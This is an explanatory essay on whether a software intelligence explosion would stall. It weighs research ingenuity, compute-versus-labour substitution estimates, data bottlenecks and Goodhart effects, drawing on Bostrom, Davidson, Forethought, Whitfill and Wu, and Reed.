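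### Could an AI need ingenuity to become ingenious?

A stall would be hardest to escape if the AI needed an ability in order to acquire that same ability. AI systems may be less useful in research the more ingenuity a problem takes. They could then take over coding and routine experiments, make them several times faster, and still fail to find the new kind of idea that would make an AI ingenious. In the made-up example, the AI's own speed would be zero and all progress would depend on outside help.

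Both sides of this argument have used the history of belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities when many uncertain facts depend on one another. Judea Pearl came up with it in 1982, but it would have run on a 1960s mainframe, so it isn't obvious that faster computers and more programmers would have produced it sooner.

But Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method in 1962, to correct errors in transmitted messages. Radford Neal recognised in 1996 that the two were the same. Gallager hadn't noticed how widely his good approximate method applied, while Pearl, who saw the general problem, at first wanted exact answers, which restricted him to simple networks. The most useful version combined Gallager's approximation with Pearl's generality. An AI that could read the whole literature with a given problem in mind might have found Gallager's paper decades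 earlier, without needing great ingenuity.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was. A hundred thousand papers contain about five billion pairs, and a researcher has to guess which few are worth combining. But if much of what people call ingenuity is noticing that a known idea fits somewhere new, wide reading and inexpensive tests could replace some of it. An AI could then use its other abilities to get partway past the bottleneck, so the problem would be less circular than it appears.

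Human researchers would also keep working if AI systems ran out of ideas. They invented today's methods without much help from AI. If they had been spending four-fifths of their time on coding and AI took all of it over, they would have up to five times as long to think. In the example, that would raise their help from 0.1 to 0.5 units a month and cut the stall from 20 months to four. This is the best case, because five times as much thinking time doesn't produce five times as many good ideas. Hardware growth would help too. If the outside help started at 0.1 units a month and doubled every year, the stall would last about 13 months instead of 20.

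People who doubt that the trap exists also point out that language models have repeatedly done things a year or two after sceptics said they never would. This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do. But we can't use it to predict how long the next gap will take to close, so someone who expects AI to become ingenious eventually could still expect a stall of several years first.

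### Bostrom's account of changing resistance

In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the difficulty of improving an AI rises and falls along the way. The chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* uses the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or AI systems put into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A problem that cuts the rate of progress to a fifth raises recalcitrance fivefold, and five times as much effort would restore the earlier rate.

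Bostrom thought people would contribute most of the effort to improve an AI until a point he called the crossover, after which the AI would contribute most of it. Beyond the crossover, the AI's capability would grow exponentially if its recalcitrance, meaning the difficulty of improving it further, stayed constant. A stall could be harder to recover from after the crossover than before it. If the AI gets stuck while people are still doing most of the work, they can carry on. Once the AI is doing most of it, getting stuck removes most of the effort at once, and the human researchers may be too few or too out of practice to make up for it.

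Yudkowsky expected bursts of progress to end at hard problems, but Bostrom emphasised that a hard problem could come first and be followed by an easy stretch. His clearest example was a digital copy of a human brain. Making the first copy would take huge advances in scanning, but improving it would mostly mean adjusting software, so recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) would drop sharply. It might rise again once people had used up the easy adjustments. For other kinds of AI, one missing insight might hold back progress, and finding it might take the AI from below human level to far above it in a single step.

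He also described how an AI's results can stall while its underlying ability keeps improving. For example, an AI might have one part that uses specialised methods and another that reasons generally, and always use whichever gives the better answer. If the specialised part stays at a score of 50 while the general part starts at 20 and gains 5 points a month, the AI's results stay flat for six months and then rise by 5 points a month. During those six months, someone who looked only at the results couldn't tell that the general part was improving.

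*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, finds this part of Bostrom's case weak. An AI whose progress stays hidden may be easier to improve than it looks, but this doesn't show that AI in general is easy to improve. A last missing insight could hold up any technology, but this seems to be rare on a large scale. Bostrom had also suggested that an AI might improve quickly once it reached human level, by absorbing what people have already written. For example, it might read through the internet, or master the contents of the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A reader commenting on the post asked why the AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet while becoming that capable. This was true of language models, which developers trained on huge amounts of online text long before the models could do research.

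The post also questions whether more effort reliably brings faster progress. Rich countries greatly increased their spending on renewable energy research around the 1979 oil crisis, yet several measures of progress in those technologies responded surprisingly little. This was a quick look at one example, but it suggests that more money may not end a stall.

Its other example concerns how far off the crossover might be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. AI systems that write most of a company's code feed back into its work far more strongly. But an AI that can't choose which problems to work on still has to wait for people to choose them.

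## Can more research effort make up for a fixed supply of computing power?

If the number of chips stays fixed, an AI company can still add research effort by running more AI researchers, or better ones. How much that speeds up progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate assumes a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), so that a single number describes how easily one input replaces the other, whatever the mix:

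Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, and each equals 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters today relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is below 0, which puts σ below 1, and substitutes if ρ is above 0. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^α × L^(1−α).

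Now suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, which leaves

maximum pace = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. If ρ is zero or above, the labour term keeps growing and there is no ceiling.

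| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law with half of the work not sped up. The rows are fairly similar in the first column of results, so a company with only ten times its present labour would struggle to tell which row described it.

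The equal weights are an assumption, and the ceiling is very sensitive to them. At ρ = −0.2, a weight of one third on computing power gives a ceiling of 243 times today's pace, and a weight of two thirds gives 7.6 times. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the company divided its money sensibly between the two, the weight on computing power was about 0.59 and the ceiling would be about 14 times today's pace, less than half the usual 32.

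### Why chips might set the limit

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson presented the sceptics' objection and then argued against it. The objection is that a huge staff of AI researchers could waste less computing power, but only until their experiments were as efficient as possible. After that, each new idea would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

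Epoch AI had made a more precise version of the argument in a blog post. It noted that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy, and cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Epoch AI concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't work out where the tenfold figure came from. He had heard that other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

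Epoch AI also said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. The case that research effort and computing power are complements therefore rests on an analogy with factories and the reasonable point that research eventually requires running experiments.

### Davidson's reasons for doubt

Davidson gave seven reasons for thinking computing power would be less of a limit than these estimates suggest, four of which are about the evidence. ρ is hard to estimate in any industry because many other things change at the same time. The existing estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. Economists like the CES formula for its convenient mathematics, and as far as Davidson knew, nobody had tested it over anything like that range.

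Another problem is that factory data show the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cited a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best employee instead of its typical one. At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited number of ordinary researchers would produce slightly less than a sixfold speedup. So either better researchers can speed up progress in ways that more researchers can't, or ρ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing, or the eight researchers guessed too high.

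Davidson also thought the ceilings were too low. He found a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because he could list many ways for abundant researchers to help, such as running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early, and tuning every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from such work. However, his estimates are judgements about the very point in dispute, and he accepted that a sceptic could simply hold that the maximum speed is low.

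His other three reasons are Yudkowsky's argument in economic form, because each describes a way around the shortage.

Research effort may substitute for computing power more easily over time, as companies reorganise. Economists tend to find higher values of ρ, meaning easier substitution between inputs, when they look at longer periods. Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent methods suited to their new mix of inputs. A sudden influx of AI researchers might achieve little at first and much more once they had redesigned the work. Davidson thought fast-thinking AIs might need only days or weeks for this, which seems optimistic if the new methods need testing on scarce chips.

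He noted that in the extreme case, enough AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic mentally and replace the computer. He didn't think this was practical. It is even less practical when the AIs run on the same chips, because an AI that does a calculation mentally uses far more computing power than a program that performs it.

He also argued that research needs computing power only as a means of running experiments. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

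He seems to have thought the most important reason was that AI can improve in several ways. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, design much better ones, build better tools around existing models, or use models to produce training data. The CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, but researchers can choose any route that needs little computing power, so the objection works only if every route needs a lot.

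Davidson concluded that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, the fixed supply of computing power would probably not block a software intelligence explosion early on, but might well do so after software had improved by a few factors of ten. He defined such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, and put the chance of one at 10–40%.

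*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. A 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years at that rate, so meeting the definition would require progress to average more than ten times today's pace. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, reaching that pace takes about 1,000 times today's labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour is enough. The table shows a threefold difference in pace between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 at 1,000 times today's labour. That is large enough to decide whether Davidson's definition is met, although he regarded values in this range as nearly equivalent until labour had grown by about 100,000 times.

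### The history of deep learning

Critics of the economists' argument also point out that if the CES formula limits what even unlimited labour can achieve with fixed computing power, it also limits what unlimited computing power can achieve with fixed labour. The history of deep learning is close to a test of this. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the current boom, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by very roughly 100 million times, while the research workforce at the frontier grew by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times.

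So computing power per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold. At ρ = −0.4, this should have cut the value of the computing power relative to that of the labour to about a fortieth of what it was, and companies should have been moving their budgets from chips to people. Instead, they have spent large and growing sums on chips.

Davidson found this convincing against the simple formula, but weaker against a version in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which use a substantial fraction (say 1%) of the computing power needed to train a leading model. Leading models have grown about as fast as the stock of chips, or faster, so the number of such experiments has hardly risen and may have fallen. On this version, companies have to buy ever more chips just to run the same number of useful experiments, which fits their actual purchases.

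His original article also addressed that version, arguing that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years as those experiments became scarcer. Progress didn't slow, but the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Even at ρ = −0.4, ten times the labour more than doubles the pace, so the growing workforce could have hidden the shortage for a decade.

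A company with OpenAI's chips would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's typical one. If faster thinking and better researchers make such a difference up to OpenAI's level, it would be odd for the benefits to run out just above the level of the people who happen to work there now. This is close to Loosemore and Goertzel's argument from coincidence.

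A sceptic can reply that companies keep research effort and computing power in balance, since they hire researchers and buy chips until neither is in large surplus. OpenAI's recent behaviour suggests that more research effort is still worth the compute it uses. In July 2026 the company reported, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used that compute for experiments instead. However, the share may have started very small, and it would make sense to devote more compute to AI labour as it improves, even if the gains from adding more were close to a limit.

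### One dataset, two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the factory numbers with an estimate from AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They first worked out what the elasticity would imply. In the equation for software progress given earlier, research effort E becomes a CES combination of research compute and labour, and AI systems that can fully replace human researchers supply more labour as software improves. Progress then becomes explosive under these conditions:

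- if σ is above 1, when λ > β
- if σ equals 1, when (1 − α)λ > β
- if σ is below 1, only when β < 0

As before, λ is how much extra research effort adds, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With σ above 1, an explosion requires r = λ/β to exceed 1. With σ exactly 1, an explosion is still possible with a fixed supply of chips, but r has to be higher. If α is 0.59, as OpenAI's reported spending suggests, r has to exceed about 2.4, and the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned earlier are all too low. With σ below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

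To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

K/H is research compute per employee, w is the wage and c is the price of computing power. If wages double relative to that price and companies respond by doubling the computing power per employee, σ is 1. If they more than double it, σ is above 1, which means they are replacing people with computing power fairly easily. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

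This gave σ = 2.58, meaning that doubling relative wages would go with a sixfold rise in computing power per employee. The inputs would be strong substitutes, with no ceiling on what more research effort could achieve. Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they measured as research compute divided by the computing power used to train the company's models that year. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

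The answers conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments became more expensive. As the relative price of each unit of computation fell, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept spending more on experiments anyway, which is how buyers respond to a price increase when they can't manage without something.

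| Data used | σ, research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate, unlike one above 1, implies a limit on how much additional research effort alone can speed up progress. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of around 325 times today's pace. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could also be slightly above 1.

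The data have serious weaknesses. Headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most importantly, the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate of how well labour replaces such experiments comes from data in which their number never varies. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the equation appears to account for 98% of the variation.

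The one-third figure may be badly wrong as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than one third as much. Some of the gap probably arises because the sources count different things as training. An error that stayed the same every year would not bias the estimates, but nobody knows whether it did.

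Whitfill and Wu noted that if the simpler version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. This counts against the simpler version but doesn't show that the other version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair because they are weak evidence for either side.

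### When software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson points out that better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose that doubling software quality A doubles both the AI labour and the number of experiments that the same chips can support. The CES formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Research effort then grows in proportion to A whatever the elasticity is, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β. This holds even if the inputs are perfect complements, because neither is fixed any longer.

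The two inputs might not improve equally. Most experiments involve training models, while AI systems doing research mostly use computing power to run trained ones, and an advance in either training or running models may do little for the other. If the inputs were complements, the one that improved more slowly would limit overall progress.

The argument also fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful. Better algorithms make each experiment more effective, but they also improve the leading models, so researchers have to run more ambitious experiments to keep up, which cancels the gain. A company could avoid this for a while by delaying its next, more capable model. It could first use each advance to run AI researchers of the current standard on less computing power, and so build up a very large workforce of them.

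Much therefore depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu used a number, x, for the benefit of extrapolating from smaller trials. If trials at a thousandth of full size were fully reliable, x would be 1,000 and a company could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu kept x constant, but Yudkowsky's argument is in effect that x would rise as AI systems became more capable, loosening the limit even without more chips, because a better researcher would learn more from a small trial.

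The evidence on small experiments is mixed. The researchers Forethought interviewed were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones. But Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, came out of a public contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible. Developers have since adopted it widely for vastly larger models.

Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests a further problem. It puts progress in basic training algorithms at about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many advances may pay off only when a company also trains larger models. In an extreme case, capability C might depend on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

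C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability here until A equals T, and after that capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. A software intelligence explosion keeps T fixed, so it would stop at that point even if researchers could run as many experiments as they wanted.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that would exploit it and had little reason to look for ones that worked well without the increase. If companies stopped getting new chips, researchers would start looking for the second kind instead, but nobody knows how many they would find.

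### Experiments that could settle it

An AI company could test this directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A different kind of experiment would test how many of the algorithms that researchers discovered in small training runs still help in large ones.

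Asking how much doubling the labour would speed up research may not reveal much about ρ. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises the pace 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4. No manager could notice that difference, yet adding labour can raise the pace without limit if ρ is 0, and less than sixfold if ρ is −0.4. An experiment would have to change the ratio of labour to computing power far more. With a hundredth of its usual computing power, a team would work at 10% of its normal pace if ρ were 0, and at about 4% if ρ were −0.4. The experiment would also have to last long enough for the team to find new ways of working. Otherwise it would measure only the short-run elasticity, which would make the bottleneck look tighter than it is.

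As of early October 2026, no AI company appears to have published such an experiment. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and in mid-September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such trials among the data they wanted from companies. A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when AI labour can replace human labour in research. It notes that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves modelling that bottleneck for future work.

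The closest published measurement comes from METR, which tests what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). It had AI agents try to speed up the small language model from the contest that produced Muon, starting from a record set in March 2026. The agents had constant access to a group of powerful chips, and experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Even those two better agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,000.

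METR didn't vary labour and computing power separately, so its results can't be used to estimate σ. But it judged that the agents had probably run more experiments than they needed, and that a more economical setup would have cut the cost without making the final model much faster. If so, these agents ran short of good ideas before computing power became the limit.

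## Can AI research go on without more data from the world?

An AI system may run short of good ideas because it has seen too few examples of good ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) starts from the fact that today's models learn very inefficiently. It estimates that language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a person ever processes. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news report from July 2026, notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars needed vastly more practice.

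Companies have trained on more data every year, but text on the web grows much more slowly than computing power. Many skills also leave no written record. People publish advice on how to negotiate, but rarely a full account of what each side said and how it turned out. Outside mathematics and programming, a computer usually can't check whether an answer is right.

Research itself has this problem. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, assumes an AI that can program better than anyone. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* objects that there is hardly any data suitable for teaching an AI to reason reliably over a project lasting months.

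### How much past progress came from data?

Models of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from software progress, meaning the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Better algorithms explain only part of that fall. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, trained small language models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text cut the computing power needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests 12-fold, while newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold. Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, so they may overlap or the measurements may be noisy.

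The researchers warned that the result may not hold for leading models. Selecting text carefully helps small models most, because they can't absorb much. Many of the design changes mattered mainly because they let companies train far larger models without the training breaking down.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most software progress. It draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better data had far more effect than most recent algorithms. If so, an intelligence explosion would require AI systems to keep improving the data.

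AI systems might be good at finding better training data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that many past improvements look like ones an automated researcher could find by training models on different data and seeing which did best. But most of the 12-fold gain came from selecting better text from the same web crawl, which can't go on forever. Millidge thought that having experts produce data for every human skill instead would be slow, extremely expensive and unlikely to lead to a sudden leap to superintelligence.

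Developers can also get more out of the text they already have. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as using new text, but that the benefit then fades quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a way to go further by training larger models with stronger safeguards against memorising and combining several of them. This method matched the usual one with 5.17 times less data. That saving is less than a factor of ten, while the gap in data use between models and people is five or six factors of ten. The method also takes a lot of extra computing power, so during a software intelligence explosion it would ease the shortage of data but worsen the shortage of computing power.

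### Forethought's answers

An AI company may need more data like the data it already has, better examples of the same skills, or examples of skills its data doesn't cover. Forethought considers each of these shortages before, during and after a software intelligence explosion.

The claim in the paper's title applies only once AI can do the research. Forethought is most cautious about the period before then. Companies have plenty of code to train on but little data that shows good research taste. Models also learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), but what they learn this way still seems to carry over poorly to new tasks. If that continues, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research or record researchers' screens. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of research, though it doesn't estimate by how much.

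From then on, Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to cause a significant delay. Software progress reduces both the data and the computing power needed for a given ability, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing its training data tenfold anyway.

Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, or they turn existing software into exercises. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. This works as long as people know things the AI doesn't. An AI that is better than the best experts needs better examples than they can give, so it has to make its own.

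One way to use synthetic data, meaning data that AI produces, is to let the current model think for a long time about each problem and then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Developers already use synthetic data in mathematics, where they can throw away the wrong answers.

Training on another model's output can be powerful. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computing power to train. But DistilBERT learned from a stronger model, and during an intelligence explosion each model would have to help produce one stronger than itself. Without an automatic check, a model's mistakes could go into the training data along with its best work.

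Forethought gives a made-up example of the delay. Suppose an AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. The bottleneck might stretch these steps to six months and one and a half months. The intelligence explosion would take two and a half months longer, but the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

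There is even a chance that progress would be easier to speed up than past trends suggest once data surpasses the best human work. If data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches that level, those trends already include the slowdown. Forethought thinks a single drop in pace is more likely, because making good examples from scratch seems very different from collecting them.

### The paradigm tax

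An AI system that does AI research has learned from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs about the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability the "paradigm tax". An AI could match human researchers on existing techniques and speed up progress for a while, then fall below the human level on the techniques it had just invented.

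Adding AI-written papers about a new technique to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because a model that needs thousands of examples learns little from a few papers. AI systems would have to write a whole literature, with programs and exercises that use the technique in many settings. They could also look for learning methods that need fewer examples, which would eventually remove the problem. People have to learn new techniques too, but thousands of copies of an AI could practise one at the same time, so Forethought expects AI to eventually become much better than people at learning them.

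Current AI agents may rarely need new data from the world, because they seldom go far from what people have written about. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares methods that agents designed for six machine-learning tasks with existing human methods. About 45% of the agents' methods used the same combination of parts as a human method, and another 28% differed from the nearest human method in a single part. But one system, MLEvolve, stayed that close only 16% of the time, so at least some agents can explore further.

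Forethought argues that the tax makes every step harder by roughly the same amount, so each step can still be quicker than the one before. That follows if the tax is constant, but the tax could rise at first, because the AI's early inventions will probably resemble methods in the human literature and later ones may not. In Chan and colleagues' example, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, progress wouldn't accelerate at all if the tax made each doubling about a third harder again than the previous one. The tax couldn't keep rising like this once the old literature had become useless, so it would probably delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

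Forethought would be surprised if the shortage of good examples and the paradigm tax together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, not a modelled result. It amounts to a mild version of Yudkowsky's staged picture, one in which AI keeps at least half its speed while it works on the problem. One reader of the article was less confident, arguing that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so an AI might need to learn about as efficiently as a person before a meaningful explosion could start.

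In reply to a similar objection, Forethought says people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce. Without people, AI would rely on constant checking and long thinking. That may be enough for AI to match human researchers overall, but AI would use a lot of computing power on the work it does worst.

### Could AI just get better at its tests?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most skills, no amount of cleverness inside a data centre can make up for a lack of data from the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people target it. An AI that improved itself against tests would seem to approach superintelligence but would do much worse in the outside world than its scores suggested.

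Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For many jobs, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently doesn't help if there is nothing relevant to learn from.

Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI can't judge success at a job it doesn't yet understand. Some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can't know for certain which product customers will prefer until they can buy it. Reed therefore expects AI systems to become superhuman at most jobs only as companies put them to work across the economy.

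Tests can mislead even in programming, where checking is comparatively easy. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Reed's case is stronger against a sudden superintelligence that is good at everything than against rapid progress in AI research. AI companies do AI research themselves, so their systems can practise on the real work and see the results. He recognises coding as an exception for much the same reason. But a company trying to make its next model more capable in general still has to judge its success by tests, which may be wrong.

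In Transformer's report, Reed extends the argument to AI research. He thinks much of what an AI would need to know is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, explained the job aloud and answered the AI's questions, he would still expect the company to need months of recordings before it could begin, fail at its first attempt, and need more time to learn how to use such data. Delays like these could stretch the explosion over several more years.

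Money might shorten some of the waits for new data. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and Transformer mentions guesses that they use around 20% of their computing power to make data. Davidson told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way." Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, sees a shortage that money doesn't quickly fix. Teaching models to resist hidden malicious instructions requires experts in such attacks, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre knows this work well, though his company benefits if its experts are hard to replace.

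### Learning to run a restaurant

Reed takes up an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. A company wants to know whether its new model runs restaurants better than the old one, and the only reliable test is to let it open and manage a real restaurant. The job involves several kinds of learning, with very different delays (the times here are only illustrative):

| Part of the job | Source of practice | Time for one round of feedback |
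|---|---|---|
| Accounts, rotas and ordering | Simulation with automatic checks | Seconds |
| What cooks and waiters do | Recordings from real restaurants | A day |
| Whether a new menu brings people back | Real customers | Six months |
| Whether the business lasts | A real restaurant | Several years |

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras. In four months, that would give an AI about 300 years of experience in each job. It would see cooks handle a busy evening thousands of times, but it would not see the full result of any menu that takes six months to judge. Past sales records would help, but only with menus that somebody had already tried.

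The AI company could run 1,000 restaurants with different menus at once. It would get 1,000 results after six months, but it could act on results only twice a year. Adding restaurants would make each round more informative but no shorter, just as faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for Yudkowsky's slow instruments.

Forethought would answer that human managers also get only a few rounds of such feedback and still learn to run restaurants. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need more, and its copies could share what they learned. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion, which would leave time for about two rounds of menus. Reed would expect the AI to arrive with detailed plans and find that real customers behaved quite differently.

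Restaurant owners might also refuse to share their records, since the AI could then help their competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them enough, or train a separate AI for each owner. But it gives an example in which three companies could each earn $3 by all selling their data, but a company that held out after the other two sold would earn $4. Each then has a reason to hold out, even though all three would gain from a deal.

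A self-improving AI can do its research without running a business such as a restaurant. Feedback in AI research can also be slow, especially from full training runs, but AI systems can produce the results themselves if they have the chips. A shortage of data in AI research is therefore often a shortage of computing power or time.

### Does a way of learning transfer?

Forethought expects an AI to develop an efficient way of learning inside a data centre and use it elsewhere, rather than to master restaurants before it leaves. Reed doubts that anyone could tell which learning method was best without testing them on varied real problems. The disagreement therefore depends more on whether a method found in software works on tasks that nobody tested it on than on how much the AI knows when it leaves the data centre.

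Forethought points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can master both. The Transformer was designed for text and now also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it for advanced mathematics. Forethought chose these examples because they worked, however. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of every game, so it could practise without outside data, but nobody has exact rules for how restaurant customers behave.

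Learning methods that computers have discovered offer a more direct test. Researchers developed DiscoRL's learning rule by training AI agents on 103 games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the rule can match or beat human-designed rules on several collections of games, but leaves open how well it performs alongside partners who are also learning. That question applies to a restaurant, where people learn and change their behaviour.

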